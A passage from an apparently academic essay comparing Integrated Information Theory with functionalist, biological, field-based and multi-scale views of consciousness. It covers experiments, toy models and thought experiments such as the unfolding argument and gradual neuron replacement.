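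The consortium tested what each theory's supporters think their theory implies about the brain, rather than φs itself, because current methods can measure those implications. Someone could accept every result and keep IIT's mathematics by proposing a different location for the complex. But IIT's supporters based their confidence in the posterior cortex on informal reasoning about wiring, and the failed prediction makes that reasoning less trustworthy.

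#### Replies and later tests

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and included each side's interpretation in their paper's supplement. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later discussion of the test, notes that GNWT's supporters have also published their own reading of the data. The paper argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements, since several theories share the predictions about where activity should occur. For example, activity in the posterior cortex would support both IIT and theories that require only local feedback between visual areas.

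Another collaboration, which includes supporters of both theories, plans to test them in monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the plan in February 2026 as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The project has not yet produced evidence for either theory. Researchers can record and manipulate individual neurons in animals, which was not possible in the Cogitate study.

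That would allow a test closer to IIT's idea of a border. Experimenters would disable a group of neurons that were already silent, without changing any other activity. IIT says the experience would change if the neurons were inside the complex, because they would have lost the power to respond, but disabling neurons outside it should make little or no difference. Most theories based on activity would predict no change in either case. It would be hard to find out what the animal experienced, since its behaviour depends on the activity that the experimenters were trying not to change.

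### When surgeons divide a brain

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the *corpus callosum*, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Under IIT, this moves the border of consciousness and splits one conscious system into two if each hemisphere then has a higher φs than the two have together.

An invented model with one unit for each hemisphere shows how this could happen. Each unit has a baseline chance of 0.5 of being on next. Its own state raises or lowers that chance by 0.2, and the other unit's state raises or lowers it by an amount representing the strength of the connection between the hemispheres. With both units off, the 2023 formulas give these values.

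| Effect of the other unit | φs of the pair | φs of each unit alone | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 | One, with both units |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.28 | One, with both units |
| 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.29 | Two, with one unit each |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | Two, with one unit each |
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 | Two, with one unit each |

The border moves when the connection still has about half its original strength. After that, the two units still influence each other and the pair's φs is still above zero, but each unit alone has a higher φs. A hemisphere is far more complicated than one noisy unit, so we can't use the model to estimate how much of a real corpus callosum surgeons would have to cut to split one conscious system into two. The model does show that, under IIT, such a split doesn't require complete separation.

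The operation doesn't separate the hemispheres completely, because they can still communicate through structures beneath the cortex. In everyday life, patients usually behave like one person. But in the experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, patients often couldn't name an object shown on their left, because its image reached the right hemisphere and speech usually depends on the left. They could still pick it out with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

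These experiments seem to support the idea of two conscious systems, but Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged that interpretation in 2017. The patients they tested could report the presence and location of an object anywhere in their visual field, in speech or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects shown on opposite sides. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

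Neither set of results settles where the border lies. Two conscious systems in one body could coordinate well, since they share eyes, muscles and a lifetime of habits, and could pick up cues from each other's movements. A single conscious system could fail to compare two things it perceives. We would need to know whether the remaining connections keep the φs of the whole above that of each hemisphere to decide between these possibilities using IIT.

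### A measure of consciousness that draws no border

Research inspired by IIT has helped doctors judge whether patients who can't respond are conscious. The best-known tool is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the proxy based on how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Researchers record that response with electrodes on the scalp.

In a conscious person, the response spreads across the cortex and differs from place to place. During deep sleep or anaesthesia, it either stays near the stimulated site or looks much the same at every electrode. The index would be low if the response faded before reaching most of the cortex. It would also be low if all the electrodes recorded the same wave, because one recording would be enough to predict the others.

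Barrett and colleagues report that PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in restful wakefulness, and that doctors have used it to assess people with brain injuries. They believe these results support IIT's general claim that consciousness combines integration with information, and they doubt that anyone would have developed the index without some version of the theory.

But PCI is a single number for the whole response, so it doesn't show which areas belong to the conscious system. If the main complex were entirely in the posterior cortex, a varied response in the prefrontal cortex could still raise the index. Moving the magnetic coil wouldn't solve the problem, because a pulse applied outside the complex could send signals into it. The electrodes also combine the activity of very large numbers of neurons, so the index can't show the grain.

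The results fit GNWT too, since broadcasting information across the brain would also produce a widespread and varied response. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a "strong" IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities, from a "weak" IIT, which looks for measurable features that accompany consciousness in particular situations. PCI supports the weak version, but the rules for borders and grain are part of the strong version.

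### Searching the brain's wiring for cores

Kitazono and colleagues have tried to draw borders directly, using a measure much simpler than φs. They look for *cores*, groups of brain regions with strong connections in both directions. Their method keeps IIT's idea of finding the weakest cut but leaves out states and probabilities.

The value of a cut through a group is the total strength of the connections in one direction or the other, whichever is smaller. If the connections from one side add up to 3 and the connections back add up to 1, the value is 1. If there are no connections back, the value is zero. The smallest value across all cuts measures how hard the group is to separate. A group counts as a core if it is harder to separate than every larger group that contains it.

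This measure allows a much faster search. The algorithm splits the network at its weakest cut, then does the same to each piece until only single regions remain. Kitazono and his colleagues proved that every core must be one of the groups that appear along the way. A network of seven regions has 120 groups of more than one member, but the algorithm needs to examine only 6. It can find every core in a network of several thousand parts.

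This method can't find the complexes that IIT defines, because it uses only connection strengths, while φs also depends on the state each unit is in and on how reliably it responds. The cores are also nested, with stronger ones inside weaker ones, and IIT would allow at most one of the nested groups to be conscious.

#### Mice and people

Kitazono and colleagues applied the method to a map of connections between regions throughout the mouse brain. The strongest cores included parts of the cortex, the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex) and the claustrum (a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex). They did not include the cerebellum. When the researchers ignored the direction of the connections, this pattern disappeared, and the cores included various regions that probably don't contribute directly to consciousness.

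The cerebellum's exclusion is useful because it can be checked against independent evidence. No region in the map has only one-way connections with the rest, so the method couldn't exclude the cerebellum as easily as IIT excludes the retina. It had to detect that the cerebellum's two-way connections were weaker. The inclusion of the thalamus and claustrum is less informative because researchers still disagree about which regions beneath the cortex are essential.

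In *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025) applied the same algorithm to fMRI recordings from 352 people at rest and during seven tasks. They divided the brain into 200 cortical regions and 32 regions beneath the cortex, excluding the cerebellum. For each pair of regions, they estimated how much one region's past activity helped predict the other's future activity, then kept only the strongest links.

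All regions beneath the cortex, including the thalamus, scored low. So the two studies place the thalamus on different sides of the border, even though they use the same algorithm. They examined different species and used different data, one measuring physical connections and the other statistical links between fMRI signals. Until researchers can explain the disagreement, they can't use the method to determine whether the thalamus belongs to the human complex.

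Within the human cortex, scores were highest around the central sulcus, which separates the main areas for movement and touch, and in the visual areas at the back. This only partly supports the posterior conjecture. Much of the prefrontal cortex scored low, as IIT's supporters would expect, but so did parts of the temporal and parietal cortex that they usually include in the posterior "hot zone" for consciousness. Some high-scoring motor areas are also in the frontal lobe.

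Taguchi and colleagues also compared their scores with reports from epilepsy patients whose cortex had been stimulated through electrodes. Patients reported changes in perception more often when the stimulated network had a higher score, with a correlation of 0.46. But the comparison involved only 17 networks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be zero. Stimulating a region can also change experience by sending signals to other regions.

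These studies use a grain chosen in advance. In the human study, each region contains an enormous number of neurons, and the scanner took one image every 0.72 seconds. The researchers also kept only slow changes, with cycles of 12.5 to 125 seconds. If the brain's true update grain is a few hundredths of a second, all the activity that matters to φs happened between one image and the next.

### Borders that change with the grain

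Choosing large regions affects more than how precisely a border can be drawn. Masanori Murayama and colleagues at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, recorded over 10,000 neurons at once across more than ten areas of the mouse cortex. They looked for *modules*, groups of neurons whose activity was correlated, while the mice were awake, asleep and under anaesthesia. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *RIKEN investigates changes in neural connections between unconscious and conscious states* (2026) describes the results.

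The neurons in each module were scattered across several brain areas and mixed with neurons from other modules. When the researchers averaged the activity of neighbouring neurons, the modules seemed to occupy separate places. The same recordings therefore gave different borders at different grains. This could happen where two modules overlap in a patch of cortex. Averaging the patch combines them, and the average may resemble the next patch more than it resembles either module.

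Grain also affected the comparison between consciousness and unconsciousness. *Single-cell resolution functional networks during unconsciousness are segregated into spatially intermixed modules* (2026) reports that modules became more separate from one another during sleep and anaesthesia, but that this was apparent only at the level of cells and not in the averaged data.

A module is a group of neurons whose activity is more closely related within the group than outside it. The neurons need not form an irreducible whole, as they must in a complex, and the study did not calculate φs. The clearer result at the level of cells also doesn't mean that consciousness has that grain, because IIT could still select minicolumns, or a mixture of minicolumns and single neurons.

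The results give reason to doubt that the border follows the regions in an anatomical atlas. IIT allows a complex to consist of scattered neurons with others in between, as long as the scattered set has the highest φs. If the brain's main complex is like that, it could include some prefrontal neurons but not their neighbours, so asking whether it includes the prefrontal cortex may be too crude. The modules' membership also changed over time, though not completely at random, so a border drawn from one recording might not hold later.

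### Where the figure of 30 milliseconds comes from

Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the brain's intrinsic units are minicolumns, the update grain might be about 30 milliseconds. They assume minicolumns for illustration and take the 30 milliseconds from studies of perception. People perceive two events as simultaneous when they happen close enough together, and perceive something as static when it changes quickly enough.

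Their source is a 2018 review by Peter White, who was much less confident that perception has a fixed grain of time. He concluded that nobody had disproved the idea that conscious perception comes in separate frames, but that the evidence did not consistently support any particular frame length. He also pointed out that rhythms in brain activity don't have to produce rhythms in experience.

Even a reliable threshold would be hard to convert into an update grain. The retina responds slowly enough to blur a rapid flicker, so two flashes could merge before their signals reach the complex, and the threshold would then reflect the speed of the eye. Hearing is faster than vision, and people can detect a gap of only a few milliseconds in a sound. IIT can accommodate this difference because the units of a complex may have different update grains, but then no single figure would describe the whole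 brain.

IIT also does not quite predict separate frames. Macro units can change state at any micro update, so different units could change at different moments within the same 30 milliseconds. Evidence for or against separate frames would therefore not settle whether the grain is 30 milliseconds.

To support the estimate properly, researchers would need a reason, based on how neurons in a minicolumn affect one another, to expect φs to be highest at 30 milliseconds. They could then check whether that figure agreed with perception. At present, the figure comes from perception, so perception can't also be used to test it.

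### Changes in firing that should not matter

The rule for grain leads to a more distinctive prediction. Because macro units have only two states, a change in firing that leaves every intrinsic unit in the same state should not change the experience.

Suppose a minicolumn counts as on if its neurons have fired at least 10 times in the last 30 milliseconds. Removing one spike leaves the minicolumn on if they have fired 14 times, but turns it off if they have fired exactly 10 times. The physical change is the same size in both cases, but only the second should affect the experience.

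Marshall and colleagues report no test of this prediction, and none of the experiments described above could test it. An fMRI scanner measures blood flow, which changes too slowly, and an electrode on the scalp or the surface of the brain combines the activity of many neurons. The RIKEN microscope can distinguish thousands of cells, but it tracks their calcium, which changes more slowly than their electrical pulses.

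A direct test would require researchers to know the units and the mapping from firing to macro states. A minicolumn of 100 neurons, followed for 30 updates of one millisecond each, has 2³⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰³) possible histories, and the mapping has to label each one on or off. According to IIT, the correct labels are those that give the whole complex the highest φs. Nobody can calculate which labels those are, so researchers would have to guess a rule, such as the threshold of 10 spikes, and IIT's supporters could blame a failed test on that guess.

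The researchers would also have to shift the firing of particular neurons by a few milliseconds while monitoring the rest of the complex. Removing one of a minicolumn's 14 spikes might leave that minicolumn on but cause another to switch off a moment later. The experience would then change, as IIT allows. A person might not notice the effect of a single minicolumn, so the experiment would probably have to alter many at once.

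Researchers would have to fix the mapping, based on the neurons' causes and effects, before asking the person about the experience. If they instead used the person's reports to choose it, counting two patterns of firing as the same macro state whenever the person reported no difference, the prediction could never fail.

An easier experiment would be to increase the firing gradually and see whether the reported experience changed in steps, but neither result could settle the question. Other theories can explain steps because neurons have firing thresholds, and a smooth change could come from thousands of two-state units switching on one after another.

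## Other views of which level matters

Anyone who rejects IIT's rule still has to decide which description of a brain or a machine matters for consciousness, or explain why no choice is needed. Some researchers look to computation, others to living tissue or physical fields. Still others study causes at several scales at once and see no reason to favor one.

### Any grain that carries out the computation

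In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth traces computational functionalism to functionalism, the broader view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. That organisation includes how the system responds to inputs and how its internal states cause one another. Computational functionalists add that the organisation that matters is a computation.

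This makes the question of grain much easier. A pocket calculator adds whether we describe it by its transistors or by its gates, and a calculator with different parts can add just as well. If consciousness is like addition in this respect, we only have to find some grain at which a system performs the right computation. We don't have to choose between finer and coarser descriptions, because the details below that grain are just how the system carries out the computation.

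Under functionalism, an ordinary computer could be conscious if it ran the right program, and the small computer that simulated four gates would have whatever experience the gates had. Neuroscientists could ignore the brain's ions and molecules if its computation depended only on which neurons fire. Functionalists have two well-known arguments against theories like IIT, in which the physical wiring matters.

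### The unfolding argument

A network without feedback can copy the behaviour of a network with feedback if it has enough parts. Suppose a warning light has to come on at the first signal and stay on. One unit with feedback can do this if it comes on whenever it receives a signal or is already on. We can do the same without feedback by sending the signals along a line of 99 delay units, each copying the one before it. A gate then receives the newest signal and the 99 delayed ones, and comes on if any of them is on. The light behaves the same way with either circuit for the first 100 updates.

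Before any signal has arrived, the single unit has a φs of 1 under the 2023 formula. Every set of units in the longer circuit has a φs of zero, because no signal returns to the unit it came from.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the possibility of such pairs to argue against IIT. Their *unfolding argument* runs roughly as follows.

1. For any network with feedback, someone could in principle build a feed-forward network that gives the same responses throughout an experiment.
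2. Under IIT, the network with feedback could be conscious, but the feed-forward network could not.
3. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what their subjects report and do.
4. Both networks would produce the same reports and behaviour, so no such test could show that consciousness needs feedback.

In 2020, Kleiner and Hoel generalised this argument to any change of mechanism that leaves the system's responses the same but, according to the theory being tested, removes its consciousness. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, points out that such arguments are also a problem for other theories, including recurrent processing theory if its supporters mean that the feedback must be physical.

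### Three networks that count coins

IIT's supporters accept that behaviour doesn't determine experience. The theory's developers illustrated this in their 2023 account of it with three small networks, each of which could run a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight valid coins. Each network has three two-state units, so it has eight joint states, one for each count from 0 to 7. A coin moves the network to its next state, and without a coin it stays in the same state.

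The three networks match in their responses and in the order of their internal states. They differ in which pattern of units stands for which count, and therefore in how the units act on one another.

| Network | φs, by the 2023 formula | Result under IIT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | One complex of three units, with the highest Φ of the three networks |
| Second | 2 | One complex of three units, with a much lower Φ |
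| Third | 0 | Two small complexes |

The third network splits because one unit, A, sends signals to B and C but receives none from them. We can build a counter of this kind by making A switch on or off at every coin. All three units start in the off state. B and C cycle through four patterns (both off, only B on, both on, only C on), moving to the next one only when a coin arrives while A is on. After eight coins, all three units are off again.

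Like PQRS, these networks are deterministic, so the amended definition gives all three a φs of zero. The general claim still holds, because two noisy networks could also behave the same way but be wired differently.

### What counts as evidence

The dispute is therefore about evidence. Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument leaves out first-person experience. A healthy adult who reports seeing red can tell from the experience itself that the report is true. The feed-forward substitute would give the same report but could not check it this way. IIT's supporters want to test the theory on people, whose consciousness nobody doubts, before applying it to anything else.

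That answers the objection that no evidence could bear on IIT. If its account of the brain predicted what people experience better than rival accounts did, we would have a reason to take it seriously for other systems. But each of us can check only our own reports against experience. Nobody could learn from an unfolded brain's reports whether it had an experience, so the claim that it feels nothing would remain an extrapolation from human cases.

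Functionalists expect the unfolded brain to have experiences like ours if it performs the right computation. Its reports can't test that view either, because they would be the same whether or not functionalists were right. The unfolding argument weakens IIT's claim to have evidence about such systems, but it provides no evidence for functionalism.

Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, raise a related problem about evolution. If an unconscious system could do everything we do, the advantages we attribute to experience might have evolved without it. Part of the answer is that a system with feedback can do the same job with fewer units. The warning light needed one unit with feedback and 100 without it. Unfolding a brain by building a new copy for every millisecond would take 3.6 million copies for one hour of behaviour.

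Simulations support this answer. Albantakis describes experiments in which small artificial agents evolved under biological constraints. Their integrated information rose over the generations if the environment was complex enough. So evolution may have favoured the kind of wiring that IIT associates with consciousness. Moon and Pae could still object that the advantage comes from the wiring and that experience adds nothing.

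### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The other argument for functionalism is a thought experiment that David Chalmers made popular. Murray Shanahan directed it at IIT in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. Tiny machines enter a person's brain, measure how each neuron responds to its inputs, and replace the neurons one by one with digital equivalents. The argument then continues:

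1. Every replacement responds exactly as the original neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
2. The person's consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist.
3. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end a person's consciousness.
4. If consciousness fades, the person goes on insisting that nothing has changed, even when no experience is left.
5. The most believable outcome is that consciousness persists, as functionalism implies.

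If chips replaced the neurons and kept their physical connections, the feedback loops would survive, and so might a high Φ. In Shanahan's version, the tiny machines therefore send each neuron's signals to an external computer that does the calculating. Once the computer simulates two connected neurons, the connection between them also exists only in software. By the end, the whole brain is a program on a conventional computer.

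Shanahan imagines that the subject is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure. The resulting "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and says he is certain of his own consciousness. Then someone shows him a scan of his head. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects Twin Tononi to give up the objection, because he is as sure of his consciousness as the original Tononi was.

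The thought experiment is more uncomfortable if the procedure is reversible. Suppose someone tortures Twin Tononi, then switches the biological neurons back on with his memories intact. Under IIT, he felt nothing at the time, although he now remembers agony. Shanahan then imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories erased before the switch back. Someone fully convinced that the digital twin feels nothing should readily accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

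A refusal shows how much confidence in IIT a person would need to act on its implications, but it doesn't show that the twin would suffer, because people have good reason to avoid even a small risk of torture.

#### How IIT's supporters can answer

Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it should prove. If consciousness depends on the material, the person's experience *would* change as the neurons were replaced. Seth adds that the person might not notice, since people aren't always aware of changes in their experience.

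Shanahan takes IIT to predict gradual fading, but the theory's rule for borders also allows a sudden change. As more connections moved into software, the complex might lose a few neurons at a time. It could then break up all at once when a small part reached a higher φs than the whole. The person's behaviour would show no sign of either change.

The 2026 rule for grain also affects the simpler version, in which each replacement chip keeps the old connections. If the chip were built like the 117-unit computer, only a small part of it could belong to a larger complex. So under IIT, the inside of each artificial neuron matters, even if the neuron sends and receives the same signals as the original.

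Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Tononi and his twin claim to be conscious because of matching chains of cause and effect, and neither has calculated the Φ of his own brain. Supporters can say that Φ measures the causal power of the neurons that produce the claim and is not an extra cause alongside them, so a conscious system really does produce the claim. But a system with hardly any Φ would make the same claim, so we can't tell from the claim alone which kind of system made it.

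### How fine must the organisation be?

Functionalists also have a problem with grain. The replacement argument assumes that we know what an artificial neuron has to copy, and the three tollbooth networks show why that isn't obvious. The networks have the same organisation if only the coins and the gate matter, and also if we include the cycle of eight internal states. Their organisation differs if we include which unit acts on which.

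A functionalist who includes that last level of detail can agree with IIT's supporters that the networks might differ in experience. That would narrow their disagreement to whether φs and Φ measure the right features of the wiring, and whether a simulated connection counts as much as a physical one.

At the other extreme is the view that only inputs and outputs matter. On this view, a system that simply looked up every answer in an enormous table could be conscious. A table covering every sequence of 100 yes-or-no signals would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Many people find it hard to believe that a table could have experiences. Albantakis asks what behaviour would show that such a table contained a global workspace, and says nobody has a method for deciding.

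Global workspace theory also has a problem with borders. A small network of neurons that broadcasts information could be part of a larger network that does the same. Albantakis points out that the theory has no principle for deciding whether the small one, the large one or both are conscious. A functionalist could accept that both are conscious, since two computations can share hardware. That would allow overlapping minds in one brain, which IIT's exclusion postulate rules out.

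Functionalists also have to limit which computations they attribute to a physical system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) warns that if we can freely choose how physical states map to computational ones, we can match any physical system to any computation. Seth gives the extreme example of a bucket of water, whose parts might briefly have the organisation of a brain if divided in the right way. The philosopher Derek Shiller proposes limits on what counts as a part, including a requirement that each part play its role through its own causal powers. IIT's rules for macro units serve a similar purpose, so someone who rejects IIT still needs rules of this kind.

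Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if consciousness is a computation, and a further assumption holds, it can't be one that a conventional computer program performs. It would have to be a *mortal computation*, Geoffrey Hinton's term for a computation that is inseparable from the hardware that performs it. If Kleiner is right, functionalists can't ignore the physical level.

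### Living matter

Seth defends *biological naturalism*, by which he means that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based. His main reason for biological naturalism is that the brain lacks the clean division between software and hardware that engineers build into computers.

Neurons use nitric oxide to signal, for example, but it passes freely through cell membranes instead of travelling along fixed connections. An artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth also cites a 2023 study in which Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels argue that some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. Firing would then also help keep such a cell alive, so a description of only its signals, without the chemistry, would leave out one of the reasons it fires.

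These examples challenge the first step of the replacement argument, because a silicon neuron might never respond exactly as a living one does. If the person's behaviour changed during the replacement, we would have less reason to think their experience stayed the same.

Seth also gives a reason to think life matters for consciousness. He holds that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Many of these guesses concern the body and help keep its blood pressure and chemistry within safe limits. He thinks emotions, and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive, come from this regulation, which extends down to single cells that constantly rebuild themselves. A computer could simulate all this without being alive, just as it can simulate a storm without producing rain.

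On this view, consciousness is unlikely in conventional AI but more plausible in systems that are more like brains or living things. Researchers studying brains may have to look below the level of the neuron, down to metabolism.

Seth doesn't claim to have disproved functionalism, and his examples don't show that chemistry contributes to experience. Nitric oxide could matter only because neurons need it to signal. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) similarly argues that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the difference doesn't prove that consciousness needs biology.

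Being alive doesn't determine a conscious system's border or grain either. A neuron and the person it belongs to are both alive, and each maintains its own boundary. If being alive were enough, both would be conscious, but Seth allows that some living systems are not. He therefore needs a further principle to pick out the conscious ones. He also says that building the brain's mechanisms "at the right level of granularity" would produce consciousness, but he doesn't say which level that is.

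#### Brains without separable levels

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru summarise *biological computationalism*, their third option between functionalism and biological naturalism, in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026). They think brains compute, but in a way that conventional computers don't, and they describe three features of this kind of computation.

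- It is *hybrid*. Neurons fire at distinct moments, but voltages and chemical concentrations change continuously, and each kind of change affects the other.
- It is *scale-inseparable*. Causes run through ion channels, the branches of neurons, circuits and the whole brain at once, so changing the physical details changes the computation.
- It is *metabolically grounded*. The brain has little energy to spend, and this shapes how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

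If consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a digital model won't become conscious just by becoming larger and more capable. But Milinkovic and Aru allow that an artificial system might be conscious if its own physical processes worked across several scales in the same way.

According to the summary in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru hold that changing a brain's activity at one scale alters the entire computation. They don't think any details of that activity can be ignored, so their view conflicts with IIT's rule for grain, under which many events inside a macro unit make no difference to experience.

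Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Ion channels open and shut at random all the time, and if every opening changed the computation behind an experience, no brain could perform the same computation twice. A weaker claim, that small changes often spread to higher levels, is much more plausible, but it is compatible with a coarser grain at which most of the small changes cancel out.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Milinkovic and Aru haven't fully shown that consciousness consists in their three features, although they connect those features with the unity of experience and its coherence over time. Brains might have these features simply because evolution had to build a conscious system out of cells with limited energy.

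### Fields instead of units

In 2014 Adam Barrett suggested rewriting IIT so that its formulas apply directly to continuous fields instead of discrete units, which would keep much of the theory. Physicists use continuous fields to describe the world at the most basic level they can test, and IIT's discrete units don't appear in those descriptions. Barrett and colleagues made the case again in 2026.

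They single out the electromagnetic field because it can form complex configurations. On this proposal, the field itself has the experience, and neurons are still crucial as the scaffold that allows a complex field to arise. This would avoid the choice between neurons, minicolumns and molecules as the units of consciousness. It might also fit brain recordings better, since electrodes record continuous voltages.

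A chip has an electromagnetic field too, so a theory based on fields wouldn't automatically rule out machines. But two chips running the same program could have very different fields, and so might differ in experience. Nobody can work out which chips would qualify as conscious, because the formula doesn't exist yet. Barrett and colleagues say they don't know whether any version of IIT can be both well defined and compatible with physics.

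A field theory would still need a rule for borders, because the field in one person's head extends, very weakly, through the skull and the air into the next person's head. Barrett and colleagues already apply IIT's rule for borders to patches of space, so a field theory could keep the rule and replace φs with a new quantity.

Continuous space makes the rule harder to apply. A finite set of units has a finite number of subsets, so at any one grain some subset must have the highest φs or tie for it. In a field, we can always move a border slightly or make it more jagged. If each such change raised φs a little, φs could keep rising without reaching a maximum, and no patch would qualify. A successful formula would have to prevent this.

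The question of grain could also return. The field inside a neuron changes sharply from one atom to the next, while the field an electrode records is an average over a vast number of atoms. Anyone who identifies experience with a field has to decide whether the fine field or the averaged one matters.

### Causes at several scales

All these proposals are about consciousness. Researchers who study *emergence*, the way large-scale patterns arise from small-scale events, ask more generally which levels have causes of their own. Their best argument comes from ordinary scientific practice. An engineer may explain a wrong total in a spreadsheet by a mistake in a formula or by a faulty transistor. Both kinds of explanation can be correct, and we don't have to choose one level for all purposes.

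One way to make this precise is to test for *closure*. As Seth explains it, a coarse description is informationally closed if knowing the finer details wouldn't improve predictions at the coarse level. It is causally closed if intervening on the details gives no more control over the coarse level than intervening on the coarse state does. Engineers design computers to have both kinds of closure, but Seth warns against assuming that brains evolved to have them.

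The earlier pair, A and B, is very nearly closed when described as one unit that is on only if both are on, because the hidden details barely change that unit's chance of coming on. The earlier neuron with a recovery unit is not closed, because whether a silent neuron can fire next depends on the hidden state of its recovery unit.

Closure and IIT's rule for grain can select different levels. The neuron and its recovery unit can together qualify as a macro unit, even though the coarse description omits the detail that best predicts the next state. A binary counter on a chip is closed at the level of its bits, but its φs is zero. So a level can be good for prediction without IIT finding a complex there, and the reverse is also true.

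A system can also be closed at several levels at once, so closure doesn't single out one level. A working computer, for example, is closed at the level of its registers and at the level of its software. Hoel's 2025 revision of his theory of causal emergence, called causal emergence 2.0, similarly takes several levels into account. It measures what each scale adds to a system's causal workings, rather than only identifying the scale with the tightest causal relations.

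This suits both machines and brains. In a brain, neurons, minicolumns and regions could all contribute something that the other levels don't. But we can't work out how many experiences there are from an account of causes alone. A brain with causal structure at five scales might have five experiences, one experience that depends on all five scales, or one experience at a single scale. Choosing between these requires a claim about consciousness itself, such as IIT's exclusion postulate.

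### Where the views part

| View | Would a digital simulation of a brain share its experience? | Could a change inside a neuron matter if its firing stayed the same? | Must one level win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | No, if the computer breaks up into small complexes | Only if it changed the state or causal powers of a unit in the complex | Yes |
| Computational functionalism | Yes, if it performs the right computation | No, if the computation depends only on firing | No |
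| Biological views | Probably not | Yes | No, if the levels are inseparable |
| Field theories | Only if the computer had the right kind of field | Yes, if it changed the field | Depends on a formula that nobody has yet |
| Emergence at several scales | No answer without a further claim about consciousness | It could matter to causes at a finer scale | No |

Functionalists and supporters of IIT could agree on every fact about the tollbooth networks, including how each unit is wired, and still disagree about whether a difference in wiring alone can affect experience.

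IIT and the biological views give similar answers about digital computers but would differ about an artificial brain with the physical wiring of a human one and no metabolism. IIT's supporters would call it conscious if its units had the right causes and effects. Seth's biological naturalism would exclude it because it isn't alive, while Milinkovic and Aru would ask whether its levels could be separated.

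Someone who accepts several levels could agree with IIT's supporters that a group of neurons has a causal structure at each of two grains, and disagree only about whether both structures can be experiences.
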